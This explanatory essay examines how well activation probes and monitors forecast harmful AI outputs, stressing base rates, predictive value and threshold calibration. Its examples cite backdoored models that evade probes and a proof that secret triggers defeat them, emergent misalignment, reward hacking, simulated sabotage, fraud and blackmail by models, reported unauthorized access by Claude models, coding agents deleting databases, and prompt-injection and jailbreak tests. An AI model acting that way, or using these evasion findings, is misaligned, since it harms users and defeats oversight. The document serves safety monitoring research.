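The claim that fanatics escape detection rests mainly on the table's middle row. In the layers that row covers, the probe failed to separate the Fanatic from a harmless model, but it also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, a third of the time. A detector with that many false alarms would be hard to use. The table also compares different models, whereas an operator usually needs to know which prompts will lead one particular model to do harm.

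A second probe read the activations after the justification, just before the hostile words. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, the average dishonest example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1, but the Fanatic scored 10.05. Such an extreme score suggests that the Fanatic's activations were unlike those of the examples used to build the probe. When Haralambiev replaced the justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had gone undetected because it treated hostility as helpful, we would expect the exact wording to matter less.

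Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe could detect certain fanatics. The proof assumes that the trigger for the harmful behavior depends on a pseudorandom function, which is a formula with a secret key whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. If a probe could predict the trigger better than chance, someone could use it to tell the function's outputs from real coin flips, which contradicts the definition of the function. In the experiment, though, the trigger was a question about weight. Anyone who knew that could have predicted hostility for every weight question from the text alone and been right about 95% of the time. Haralambiev accepts that nobody knows how complex such triggers are in practice.

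Applying the proof to activations also assumes that anyone could compute them from the prompt, but the model computes them with its weights, which contain the secret key. A model that behaves differently when the trigger is present has to detect it, and a probe might be able to read the result from the activations. The proof may apply better to the prompt state than to later states, because some models might need to write out their reasoning before they can recognize the trigger.

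A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes that fail because they were trained in the wrong context, even though another linear probe could still detect the information. Haralambiev trained the probes on questions about the model's intentions and conduct. A response probe trained on the Fanatic's own hostile and friendly responses wouldn't depend on signs of inner conflict.

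*Telling FIBS* (2026) supports a narrower version of Haralambiev's argument. It trained probes on ordinary falsehoods, then tested whether they could detect when models falsely denied hidden goals that researchers had trained into them. On all but the smallest model, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for every hidden goal except deliberate underperformance in mathematics, where it was 0.63. That rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior. The model may not have represented itself as having the goal until it saw the example, in which case its denial without the example wasn't a lie. However, these probes read finished answers, so they detect deception rather than forecast harm.

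### Changes of character

Training can change a model's character more broadly than anyone intended. Models trained on a narrow set of bad advice, such as dangerous medical tips, sometimes give harmful responses to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In one remedy, inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. The model then ties the bad behavior to that instruction and usually behaves well without it, although other instructions can bring the behavior back.

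Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the prompt state reveals which ones. For each system prompt *t*, meaning an operator's standing instructions to the model, they calculated

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here *h* is the prompt state and *μ* is the average prompt state over the training examples, including the malicious instruction. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The researchers then measured how often each system prompt led to harmful responses on a different set of questions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average rate was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the malicious one.

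Similarity in the prompt state had a rank correlation with the rate of harm of 0.89 for this model and 0.77 for a larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. However, the method forecasts an average rate for each system prompt, not which responses will be harmful. Some of the prompts also asked openly for bad advice, which made part of the ranking easy. The researchers introduced the bad advice deliberately, but its spread to unrelated questions was a side effect.

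Kwon and colleagues build on a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues about persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations linked to character traits. Chen and colleagues showed that activations at the last token of a prompt can predict the traits that the prompt induces. A prompt that induces a trait works much like a request for it, so this finding doesn't show that a probe could predict a trait nobody asked for.

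*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on natural drift, from three ordinary models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers averaged each model's activations while it acted as its usual assistant self, and again while it played characters such as a ghost or a bard. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a response's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character. In long conversations with simulated users, the models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama-3.3-70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

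The text of the conversation predicted much of this drift. A regression on the meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next response would fall, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response.

A model can drift from its usual character without becoming harmful. Lu and colleagues had the models play 275 roles for one turn, then asked a harmful question in the next. The model's position during the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful responses in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from their usual character, but the one playing the demon gave more harmful responses. Models close to their usual character very rarely gave harmful responses, so the position is more useful for ruling out harm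 than for predicting it. Because the test used assigned roles and harmful questions, it is still unknown whether the position can predict harm when a model drifts on its own in an innocent conversation.

### Harm that nobody planted

Even when researchers study behavior described as emergent, they often begin by training models to do it. For example, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studies models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. Its monitor learned from one model trained entirely on examples of such cheating and another trained on none. The models used to test the monitor had also been trained on such examples, which made up 5% to 90% of their training data.

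Other researchers provoke harm without training the model to do it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experimental scenarios. These cases are closer to natural misbehavior, but a model may act differently in an experiment than in real use. In Anthropic's 2025 simulations of blackmail and similar conduct, one model misbehaved more when it stated the situation was real than when it stated it was in a test. At the time, Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behavior in real use.

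Unplanned harm has since occurred outside the simulations. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and the fourth by examining transcripts that the search had missed.

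Four incidents are far too few to train a probe or measure its accuracy. If a probe had flagged three of the four in advance, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

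## What happens to a good forecast when harm is rare?

As harm becomes rarer, a larger share of a probe's flags are wrong, even if the probe stays the same. The invented probe from the opening section flags 80% of harmful responses and 10% of harmless ones. If one response in five is harmful, 67% of its flags are right, but if one in 1,000 is harmful, only 0.8% are. A probe can still be useful at such rates, but mainly for choosing which responses to examine more closely.

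### When a valid sign adds errors

Psychologists faced this problem with their own tests. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than predicting from base rates alone. They complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so nobody could tell whether most tests met this standard.

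Let *s* be a probe's sensitivity, *q* its false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate of harm. The share of responses that the probe gets wrong is

(1 − s)b + q(1 − b)

Someone who ignores the probe and calls every response harmless is wrong only about the harmful ones, a share of *b*. The probe therefore makes fewer errors only if

s·b > q(1 − b)

which means that its correct flags must outnumber its false ones. For the invented probe, this requires a base rate above 1 in 9, or about 11%. At a base rate of 2%, the probe makes 1,020 errors in 10,000 responses, while always answering "harmless" makes 200.

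The probe's flags are still informative at that base rate, because a flagged response is seven times as likely to be harmful as an average one. The total number of errors doesn't show this, because it counts a missed harmful response and a false alarm equally.

### From sensitivity to predictive value

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive value. Sensitivity is the chance of a flag given harm, and predictive value is the chance of harm given a flag. Bayes' rule connects them:

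P(harm | flag) = P(flag | harm) × P(harm) / P(flag)

Flags come from both harmful and harmless responses, so P(flag) is s·b + q(1 − b), and

positive predictive value = s·b / (s·b + q(1 − b))

For 10,000 responses, the invented probe gives these results:

| Base rate | Harmful responses | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
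| 2% | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

At the lowest base rate, a reviewer would have to read about 126 flagged responses to find a harmful one. The probe's AUROC is the same in every row because it compares harmful responses with harmless ones and doesn't depend on the number of each.

Doctors face almost the same numbers. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a question that the researcher Eddy put to about 100 physicians. A mammogram detects 79.2% of breast cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy patients. If a patient's risk was 1% before the test, a positive result raises it to only 7.7%. Eddy reported that physicians erred by neglecting the base rate.

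When harm is rare, reducing false alarms improves a probe's predictive value much more than catching more harm does. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the invented probe's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase its predictive value only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.1% instead would increase its predictive value to 44%.

For this reason, He and colleagues report how much harm their probe catches when it falsely flags no more than 1% of harmless responses. Their changes raised this sensitivity by about 36% compared with strong existing probes, while the AUROC rose only from 0.974 to about 0.982. Even a 1% limit is loose when harm is very rare. If 1 in 1,000 responses were harmful, a probe that caught them all but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones would be right about only 9% of the responses it flagged.

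### Predictions of rare violence

US courts face the same problem when they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) examined COMPAS, a risk score that influences these decisions, using records of 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida. The score labeled as high risk 39.6% of the people who later reoffended violently and 9.2% of those who did not.

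Dividing sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, here 4.3. It connects the odds of violence before and after a flag:

odds after a flag = odds before × s/q

In Broward County, 17.3% of people reoffended violently, so the odds were 0.21 before a flag. A flag had a likelihood ratio of 4.3, which raised the odds to 0.90, or a 47% chance. Pollanen then kept the same likelihood ratio and lowered the base rate. In most places, police rearrest only 2% to 5% of defendants for a violent felony before trial.

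| Base rate | 17.3% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 47% | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Flagged people detained per violent offense prevented | 2.1 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

Only the 17.3% column comes from observed outcomes. The Broward County data used a broader definition of violence than the lower rates do, and COMPAS might separate people better or worse on the narrower one. But it would need a likelihood ratio of 19 at a 5% base rate, and 49 at 2%, for half of its flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that current instruments reach only 2 to 6.

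Recalibration can't close the gap, because it corrects the stated probabilities without changing how people are ranked. Any threshold therefore selects one of the same groups as before, with the same share of violent people in it.

A stricter threshold can raise the likelihood ratio, but how much this helps depends on how well the scores separate the two groups. The following examples assume that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. At a 3% base rate, an instrument with an AUROC of 0.70 would need a threshold so strict for half of its flags to be right that it would catch fewer than 1 in 10,000 violent people. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a probe with an AUROC of 0.983, the figure for Llama in Li and colleagues' main test, could also have half of its flags be right and still catch about 35% of harmful responses.

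That comparison favors probes, but nobody has confirmed it at such an extreme threshold. The probe would have to flag at most about 1 in 2,900 harmless responses, and the Llama test contained only 951 harmless responses, too few to measure a rate that low.

False alarms may also fall mostly on particular people. COMPAS wrongly labeled 14.2% of Black defendants as high risk for violence, compared with 4.9% of white defendants. Pollanen argues that heavy policing adds arrests and charges to the records of people who would never be violent, though the COMPAS data can't prove that this caused the difference. In an invented example, a lightly policed group and a heavily policed group have the same 3% rate of violence, but 64% of flags are right in the first group and only 11% in the second.

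Something similar could happen to experts who use language models. In a study by He et al., probes for weapons-related requests often raised false alarms on harmless text with sensitive biological terms. A biologist could therefore set off many more false alarms than other users without being any more likely to ask for something harmful.

### Why "safe" verdicts look accurate

Rarity has the opposite effect on predictions that someone is safe. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* (Singh, Grann and colleagues, 2012) describes a short screening tool built from the records of 13,806 patients discharged from hospital in Sweden. A patient gets one point each for being male, being young, having a criminal conviction, abusing alcohol and abusing other drugs. Anyone with fewer than two points counts as low risk.

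Singh and colleagues developed the tool on half of the patients and tested it on the other half. Of the 2,288 patients in the test half whom it rated low risk, 2,280 (99.7%) had no conviction for violence within a year of discharge.

But violent convictions were rare among all the patients. In the development half, courts convicted only 47 of 6,645 people in the first year, so predicting no convictions would have been right 99.3% of the time. The tool's AUROC in that half was 0.67, which is ordinary for this field. In the test half, 0.35% of its low-risk group were convicted, about half the 0.71% average in the development half, which is useful but much less impressive than the 99.7% figure makes it seem.

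The instruments that Fazel and colleagues reviewed look worse by this measure, since only 91% of their "safe" verdicts were right. But they may have been more informative, because a "safe" verdict lowered the estimated risk from 32% to 9%.

When harm is rare, even a useless test can be highly accurate when it labels a response safe. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful and a coin toss decides the label for each. About 5,000 responses will be labeled safe, and about 4,995 of them will be safe, so the "safe" labels are 99.9% accurate. To judge a test's "safe" labels, readers need to compare the rate of harm among the responses labeled safe with the rate among all responses. In this example, both rates are about 0.1%.

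### Alarms about coding agents

Studies of language models often test monitors on sets where half the cases are harmful. This makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use, where harm is rarer. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on records of coding agents. Half of the 216 records in its main test included a violation, such as stealing data or deleting a database, and the other half showed an agent completing the same kind of task properly.

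The monitors read each proposed step before the agent carried it out. One was the language model GPT-4.1-mini, and another searched for 847 fixed text patterns. A third used the patterns first and sent only unclear steps to GPT-4.1-mini. None of them read activations, but Bayes' rule applies to them in the same way. The last two columns show the share of alarms that would be right:

| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms | Right at a 50% base rate | Right at an 8.1% base rate |
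|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 94% | 60% |
| Text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 53% | 8.9% |
| Patterns, then GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 44.4% | 63% | 13% |

At the lower base rate, an alarm from the text patterns hardly changes the estimated risk. Even in records that did contain a violation, over three-quarters of the alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong.

The 60% figure for GPT-4.1-mini is uncertain because it depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from about 6 alarms on 108 harmless records. The true rate could plausibly be from 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put the share of correct alarms between 77% and 42%. The harmless records also closely resembled the harmful ones, so false alarms may be less common on ordinary work.

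Felicia and colleagues chose the 8.1% base rate when they assembled a larger collection of records, and it isn't a measured rate of misconduct. PreAct-Bench used a similar figure. With the same monitor, 15% of alarms would be right if 1% of tasks involved a violation, and 1.7% if 0.1% did.

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a small test can still be wrong about most of its flags when harm is rare. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On English messages about romance scams, the service caught 85.5% of harmful messages and flagged no harmless ones, so every flag was correct. But the test had only about 115 harmless messages, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of real messages were harmful, only about 20% of flags would be correct.

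### One harmful response in 94

When harm is rare, a test set may also contain too few harmful responses to measure sensitivity. The test by Wang and colleagues mentioned in the opening section used Qwen3-8B's responses to HarmEval prompts. Its scores are consistent with a set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful.

A text classifier that called all 94 safe would have an accuracy of 93/94, which is the reported 98.94%. Its F1 for harmful responses would be zero, and its F1 for safe ones would be

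2 × 93 / (2 × 93 + 1) = 99.47%

The average of the two is the reported macro F1 of 49.73%.

ForeSight also made one error, but its scores fit a false alarm rather than a miss:

F1 for harmful responses = 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 1) = 66.67%

F1 for safe responses = 2 × 92 / (2 × 92 + 1) = 99.46%

Their average is the reported 83.06%.

The paper's appendix supports part of this reconstruction. All three judges agreed on 467 of Qwen's HarmEval responses, of which 458 were safe and 9 harmful. A random test set of 94 of these would contain about two harmful responses on average, so a set with only one is plausible.

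But the appendix also gives the test set as one-tenth of the data, or about 47 responses. One error in 47 gives an accuracy of 97.87% and no errors gives 100%, so 98.94% is impossible. A test set of 94 would be one-fifth of the data. Nine of the ten accuracy figures for these responses are possible with 94, and figures for other prompt collections also fit one-fifth. The stated split is therefore probably wrong, though only the original data could settle it.

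If ForeSight flagged the only harmful response in the test, its measured sensitivity was 100%, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 2.5%. More harmless responses wouldn't narrow that range. Researchers need more harmful ones, which are hard to find when the model rarely produces them.

### How rare is harm in real use?

An operator needs the base rate from real use to calculate predictive value there, and test collections can't supply it. Felicia and colleagues had seen coding agents misbehave in commercial systems, but they judged these events too rare for statistical analysis and couldn't release the private records, so they had other models write the test records.

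Figures from earlier sections allow a rough estimate of how often chatbots respond harmfully. PreAct-Bench puts the share of malicious requests in real conversations at 8%. In a test by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. If both rates applied to the same service, about 0.13% of responses would be harmful, or 1 in 780. Real attackers use jailbreaks, which would raise this rate, but many malicious requests are milder than those in the test. The estimate also leaves out harm from innocent requests. It shows only that a base rate near 1 in 1,000 is plausible.

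Some harms are much rarer. Anthropic found three of the unauthorized-access incidents described earlier by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. A probe with a 10% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 14,100 harmless transcripts.

Data from a production system can give an upper limit on the base rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 1 in 2,000, where an exchange is a user's prompt and the model's response.

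The flag rate isn't the rate of harm, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. But correct flags can't outnumber all flags, so if *F* is the share of traffic flagged,

s·b ≤ F, and therefore b ≤ F/s

If the system caught 80% of harmful exchanges, at most 0.0625% of traffic, or 1 in 1,600 exchanges, could be harmful in this way. The true rate could be far lower.

The same figures give the predictive value, the share of flags that are right, which is s·b/F. Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of them. Only 1.8% of its flags would then be right, even though it flags very little traffic. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, 18% would be right. Cunningham and colleagues' low flag rate therefore means that the system disturbs few users, but not that its flags are usually right.

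### Setting a threshold by the cost of errors

A low predictive value doesn't make a flag useless. Whether to act on it depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a missed harmful response. Suppose a probe gives a response a probability *p* of being harmful. Letting the response through has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Stopping it is better when

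p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of harm, which also minimizes the expected number of errors. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, acting on every flag from the invented probe is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 125 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss could be that bad when the model gives instructions for a biological weapon, but hardly when it tells a rude joke.

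The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. In a survey that Pollanen cites, US federal judges said that "clear and convincing evidence", the federal standard for detaining a dangerous defendant before trial, means a probability of about 75% on average. In the formula, a 75% threshold corresponds to counting a wrongful detention as three times as bad as a violent offense that detention would have prevented. Asking a model to rewrite a harmless answer does far less harm than detaining someone wrongly, so an operator can accept a much lower threshold.

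Singh and colleagues chose their cutoff by weighing the harm of a false flag against the harm of a missed case, though they didn't quantify either. A flagged patient would receive a fuller assessment, while a missed one might hurt somebody, so they set a low cutoff of two points. In the development half, this caught 41 of the 47 people with a conviction in the first year, but it also flagged 4,245 others. Raising the cutoff to four points would have reduced the false flags to 848 but caught only 14 of the 47, and only 1.6% of flagged patients would have had a conviction within the year. With an instrument this weak, changing the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other without making the flag reliable.

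### Screening in two stages

A cheap screen followed by a more careful check can reduce both false alarms and cost. Suppose a judge model catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. An operator could give it every response, or only those that the invented probe flags. With 100 harmful responses among 100,000, the results would be:

| Method | Responses the judge reads | Harmful responses caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
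|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 100,000 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Probe, then judge | 10,070 | 76 | 200 | 28% |

The screen cuts the judge's work by 90% and makes its alarms six times as likely to be right, but 24 harmful responses get through instead of 5. An operator can catch some of those by lowering the probe's threshold, which sends more responses to the judge.

This calculation assumes that the probe and the judge make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same alarming words, the judge will flag many of the harmless responses that the probe passes to it. If it flagged 10% of them instead of 2%, only 7% of the final flags would be correct.

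Singh and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for psychiatry. A full assessment with a structured tool takes about 15 hours on average, according to a survey they cite. In the test half of their sample, about a third of the patients would have skipped that assessment based on five questions, although eight of those patients had a violent conviction within a year.

Li and colleagues tested the idea with probes in their earlier work. When they sent the judges only 35% of the cases, the combined system kept 99% of the AUROC that the judges had alone. This result is probably optimistic, because they picked both the best probe and the 35% point after seeing the scores. AUROC also measures how well the system ranks cases, while safety depends most on how many harmful responses it catches. A service with millions of users might not be able to afford a judge for a third of its traffic.

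Kramár and colleagues at Google use a language model only when their probe's score doesn't clearly indicate harmless or harmful behavior. The combined system used the language model less than 10% of the time and missed fewer harmful cases than the language model did alone. It can catch cases the language model would miss because a confident flag from the probe is final, whereas the judge in the table can reject any flag. In one comparison, a probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made better predictions than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The work informed the probes that Google now uses to detect attempted cyberattacks.

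Letting the first stage make final decisions works only if that stage is accurate. The combined monitor in Felicia and colleagues' test had a similar design, with text patterns in place of the probe. It caught fewer violations than GPT-4.1-mini alone and raised eight times as many false alarms, because it decided many cases from the patterns alone, without passing them to GPT-4.1-mini. Google's best probes, by contrast, were about as accurate as its language models at the same task.

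Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic began with a single language model that read the prompt and response together as Claude wrote. They then added a smaller language model that screened all traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Together with other improvements, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4, but the small model still had to read everything and accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation.

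In the final version, a linear probe screens exchanges first, using activations that Claude has already computed. The exchanges it flags go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate language model. This system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the original single model. Its flag rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. Because a flag from the first probe leads only to a second check, Anthropic can set that probe to flag much more traffic than it would be willing to block.

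Saving compute would matter little if attackers could easily get past the low-compute first stage. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system, and counted as a serious weakness any attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. The participants found 2 in 226,000 attempts on the single model and 5 in 569,000 on the version with two language models. These rates are nearly the same, but with so few successes, the true rates could differ considerably. Experts outside the paid program also found attacks on the two-model version that worked on all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

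The version with probes resisted attacks best, and in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but attackers' success rates don't measure what share of ordinary harmful exchanges it would catch.

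## Do probabilities and thresholds hold on new prompts?

Probabilities and thresholds often don't hold on new prompts. A risk instrument or a probe can still rank new cases well while its probabilities are twice as high as they should be. A threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% can produce 15% or 20%. Good ranking in a test therefore doesn't guarantee that the probabilities or alarms will be reliable in use.

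### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The VRAG sorts offenders into nine risk bands. For each band, the manual gives a rate of violent reoffending, which its developers took from the Canadian offenders they studied. Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, checked those rates in Zurich. They followed 206 men for seven years after release and copied the original study's design as closely as they could. The AUROC was 0.72, which is ordinary for the VRAG, but most of the stated rates were far too high:

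| Band | Men | Stated rate | Zurich rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 22 | 12% | 0% |
| 4 | 41 | 17% | 10% |
| 5 | 41 | 35% | 15% |
| 6 | 43 | 44% | 19% |
| 7 | 34 | 55% | 32% |
| 8 | 8 | 76% | 50% |
| 9 | 7 | 100% | 43% |

Nobody fell into the lowest band. In five of the nine bands (3, 5, 6, 7 and 9), the stated rate was outside the 95% interval around the Zurich rate. At the stated rates, about 75 of these men would have reoffended violently, but 37 did.

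Rossegger and colleagues put the average error at 21%. This is a root-mean-square error in which each band counts in proportion to its number of men:

error = √[ Σ_k n_k (stated_k − observed_k)² / 206 ]

Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the top band accounts for about a quarter of the sum under the root even though it contains only seven men. The AUROC doesn't reflect these misses, because men in higher bands mostly did reoffend more often.

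The stated rate for band 7 is 55%, but earlier studies that Rossegger and colleagues list found rates from 29% to 80%, so Zurich isn't an exception. Some of that spread comes from different follow-up periods and definitions of reoffending.

A label such as "high risk" is no more stable across samples than a percentage. Researchers have applied eight common instruments for assessing the risk of violence to 57 samples totaling 13,045 people. In the median sample, 12.9% of those rated high risk became violent per year. The figure was below 6.5% in a quarter of the samples and above 19.0% in another quarter. Chance explains little of this variation. Part of it follows the local level of violence. For each additional percentage point of violence among people not rated high risk, the odds of violence in the high-risk group were 7% higher, so a difference of 10 points roughly doubled the odds.

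Scales that predict sexual reoffending show the same pattern. *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* (Helmus, 2021) reports that these scales rank people consistently in different settings, but that their absolute probabilities vary from sample to sample. Helmus thinks the most likely reason is that people with the same score differ in dynamic risk factors that the scale leaves out. Some US states can detain people after their sentence ends if they are likely enough to reoffend, which in Washington State means a probability above 50%. Helmus finds it ironic that such a severe decision depends on the least reliable figure a risk scale provides.

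### Local recalibration

Rossegger and colleagues propose local norms as a remedy. Assessors would keep the instrument's scores but replace its stated rates with rates from the place where they use it.

The simplest correction needs only the local base rate:

new odds = old odds × (local base odds / original base odds)

In the Canadian sample, 31% reoffended violently (odds of 0.45), compared with 18% in Zurich (odds of 0.22). Correcting for this difference means multiplying each band's odds by about 0.49. This lowers the expected rate for band 6 from 44% to 28%, which is closer to the observed 19% but still too high. Across all bands, the expected number of reoffenders falls from 75 to about 51, compared with the actual 37. The correction doesn't change the top band's stated rate of 100%, because its odds are infinite.

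A fuller correction uses local outcomes. An operator can collect labeled responses from real users and fit

log-odds of harm = a + c × (probe score)

while leaving the probe's own weights alone. As long as *c* is positive, the ranking stays the same and only the probabilities change. Two numbers take far less data to fit than 4,096 weights, but the operator still needs some harmful responses from real use, and these are scarce. A threshold that only has to limit false alarms is easier to set, because it requires only harmless cases.

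### A monitor that caught nothing

Gao tested such thresholds in the experiment with an attacker's planted instructions. The agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, was working on a user's task when a tool returned text containing these instructions. The monitors had to predict, before the agent's next step, whether it would follow the planted instructions. Gao ran each case up to ten times. A case counted as harmful if the agent achieved the attacker's goal in at least one run, and as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one safe run.

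Gao set the thresholds on one group of user tasks and tested them on another:

| Forecast based on | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.79 | 2 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
| Activations at the last token | 0.80 | 2 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 18.7% |
| Text and last-token activations | 0.80 | 1 of 38 | 22 of 38 | 20.0% |
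| Activations averaged over the request | 0.92 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 0% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the stricter limit. Its AUROC of 0.92 somewhat exaggerates its lead, because it compares single runs while the other three monitors' AUROCs compare whole cases. But even a monitor with a fair AUROC of 0.92 could catch nothing. Suppose that 6 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 94 score lower than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that allows at most five false alarms must be higher than the score of at least one of those six cases, so it is also higher than the score of every harmful case, and the monitor catches none of them.

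The other three monitors caught more than half of the harmful cases at the 10% limit, but only by raising nearly twice as many false alarms as the limit allowed. The last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 safe runs. If the test tasks had resembled the tasks used to set the threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been below 0.2%, so chance is a poor explanation. At the 5% limit, every correct alarm came from tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from Slack tasks, so its false-alarm rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

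Gao planned for at least 40 harmful cases and got 38, all from one model and one kind of attack. The results are good evidence that an alarm can be useless despite a high AUROC, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Why a 5% limit takes 59 harmless cases

As with the fraud filter described earlier, a small test with no false alarms may just be lucky. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, the chance of no alarms in *m* independent harmless cases would be 0.95^*m*. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, the operator needs

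0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

which rounds up to 59 cases. A 10% limit takes 29 cases, a 1% limit takes 299, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995.

With only 59 harmless cases, the threshold has to be as high as the highest score among them, which may be too high to catch much harmful behavior. More cases allow a lower threshold. Gao had 100 harmless cases for the agent test and could use the second-highest score for the 5% limit. The refusal test had 372, so Gao could use the twelfth-highest.

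The cases must also be independent. In Gao's web-browser test, the monitor took a reading before every action, producing 2,237 readings in the test runs alone. But the data for setting the threshold contained only 23 distinct harmless tasks. Because readings from the same task resemble each other, Gao counted tasks rather than readings. Although the monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, 23 tasks were too few to certify a threshold for even a 10% limit.

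### How 5% becomes 40%

False alarms add up over an agent's task just as they do over repeated readings of one response. If each of *n* independent chances has a false-alarm rate *p*, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reading has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm during a task is 23% with 5 readings, 40% with 10 and 64% with 20. With ten readings, the rate for the task would stay at 5% if they always agreed, and would be 50% if no two ever raised an alarm on the same task. An operator therefore can't work out how many users it will interrupt from the rate per reading alone.

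Operators can fix this by setting the threshold using whole tasks instead of single readings. They record the monitor's highest score on each harmless task, then set the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it. This controls the share of harmless tasks that trigger a false alarm, but it requires a higher threshold. If the monitor takes ten independent readings per task, keeping false alarms to 5% of harmless tasks requires a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per reading.

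A monitor may catch a much smaller share of harmful cases when an agent can retry than when it has only one attempt. When Gao counted one run per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% limit. With ten runs per case and a new threshold to match, it caught 2 of 38. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because using ten runs also changes which cases count as harmful.

### From curated prompts to real users

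Researchers often set thresholds on tidy public collections, while real users write in other ways. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how much this matters for detectors of jailbreak prompts. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts that people had typed into real chatbots, from the collections ToxicChat and WildChat. These are the results for a linear probe:

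| Model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
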